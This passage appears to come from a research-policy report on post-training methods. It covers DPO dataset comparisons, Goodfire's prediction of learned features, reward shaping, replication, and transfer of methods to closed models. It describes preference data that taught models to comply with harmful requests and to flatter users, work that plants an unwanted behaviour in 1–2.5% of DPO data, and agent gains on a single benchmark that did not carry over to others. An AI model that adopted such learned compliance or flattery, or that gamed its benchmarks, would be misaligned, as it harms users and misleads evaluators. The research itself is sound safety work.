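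Companies can also make commitments voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. These frameworks describe the tests and precautions a company intends to apply as its models improve, so they are a natural place to commit to a specific safeguard.

### Moving academic work to data, evaluation and replication

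By late 2025 researchers had proposed many alternatives to the DPO loss, but *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that nobody had systematically compared the open datasets used with DPO while keeping the training the same. It compares five, two for general use, two for helpfulness and one for code. Developers in the panel mostly kept the original loss and worked on the answer pairs, so academics had been putting a lot of effort into the loss when it mattered less to these developers than the data.

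A study by the interpretability company Goodfire shows what academics could do instead. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examined Dolci, the preference dataset that the Allen Institute built for Olmo 3. They wanted to predict what a model would learn from the dataset before anyone trained on it:

1. They ran the chosen and rejected answers through a model and recorded which internal features were active. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as refusing a request.
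2. They grouped related features, and grouped pairs of answers on similar topics.
3. Within each group of pairs, they measured which concepts were more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.
4. They predicted that DPO would strengthen those concepts, then trained a model and checked.

The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed. A version focused on particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%.

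The researchers found that some pairs taught the model to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes a prompt that asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world and find a drug dealer. The chosen answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses. After DPO on Dolci, models were more likely to answer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was an improvement. The Allen Institute's own average safety score for Olmo 3 had barely changed during DPO. Although the tests were different, this suggests that an average can hide this kind of problem.

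The fix that worked most consistently was reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

r′(y) = r(y) − λ s(y)

Here s(y) measures how strongly answer y shows the concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose an answer that complies with a harmful request has a reward of 1.2 and a concept score of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 0.2 and a concept score of 0. With λ at 0.5, the compliant answer's lead shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5. With λ at 1.5, the refusal leads by 0.5. The developer can therefore make the model more cautious than the original data would.

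Bhalla and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. It generally increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Narrower problems were harder to fix. Of the four the team tried to correct, including flattery of people who asked nonsensical physics questions, only the invention of web links on sensitive topics fell by a statistically significant amount. Goodfire is building these techniques into a product, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

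The study depended on the Allen Institute (Ai2) publishing nearly everything. According to Ai2, Goodfire used the individual answer pairs, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and standard tests, which let it change one part of the process and compare the result with the official Olmo models. Ai2 also describes a study by Matlin and Chakraborty of how individual training documents affect a model's answers. They chose Olmo 3 because they needed to confirm that it had been trained on those documents.

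Working within a real training recipe can also change the findings. Researchers often study an unwanted behavior by adding it to a finished model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares this with adding the behavior during a small Olmo 2 model's normal DPO stage, by mixing it into roughly 1% to 2.5% of the data. The paper reports that interpretability results depend strongly on the method used.

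Replication most directly helps a funder estimate the first term, the chance that a method works. Li's comparison of post-training algorithms shows that replication can be cheap, and outside tests of TAR were more informative than another paper proposing a similar defense would have been. Automated researchers also make evaluation more valuable. When Chen and colleagues let their agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other benchmarks, so somebody has to build several good benchmarks for each failure.

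A funder who had stopped supporting new algorithms in 2022 would have turned down DPO, the most successful university-led method in the panel. Large developers can also produce far more data than a university can, and may keep only the prompts from an academic dataset. The evidence therefore supports moving only some of the money, particularly from small changes to the DPO loss, and continuing to fund algorithms that would replace something expensive.

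### From open models to closed ones

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, but many people use closed ones, whose developers tend to publish less about training. In Strauss and colleagues' data, the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding research for competitive reasons.

Bengio and colleagues write, without giving examples, that closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models and that ideas also move the other way. The panel has clearer evidence of ideas, such as PPO and deliberative alignment, moving from closed models to open ones.

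How well uptake in open models predicts uptake in closed ones probably depends on the technique. Every developer faces memory limits and unstable training, so a reinforcement learning method that is widely used in open models is more likely to be used in closed ones too. OpenAI and Google also make both kinds of model and have little reason to use entirely separate methods for each. Tamper resistance is different because a company that keeps its weights private has much less need for it. Closed developers also have safeguards outside the model, so they may rely less on training the model to refuse.

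In one test on a closed model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the released model. It was trained on only about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. Public data can therefore improve a closed model, at least on the audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing for. The experiment is not evidence that Anthropic trains its released models this way, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

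A funder should therefore estimate the benefit from use in closed models separately, with a wide range. Suppose such use would bring the first invented project an extra benefit of 3, and its chance is between 10% and 60%. This adds between 0.15 and 0.90 to the project's original 0.30, so the benefit that nobody can observe might exceed the benefit that the panel measures. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give outside researchers secure access to records of each high-risk system, including its training methods and known limitations. With those records, coders could fill in the same grid for closed models.
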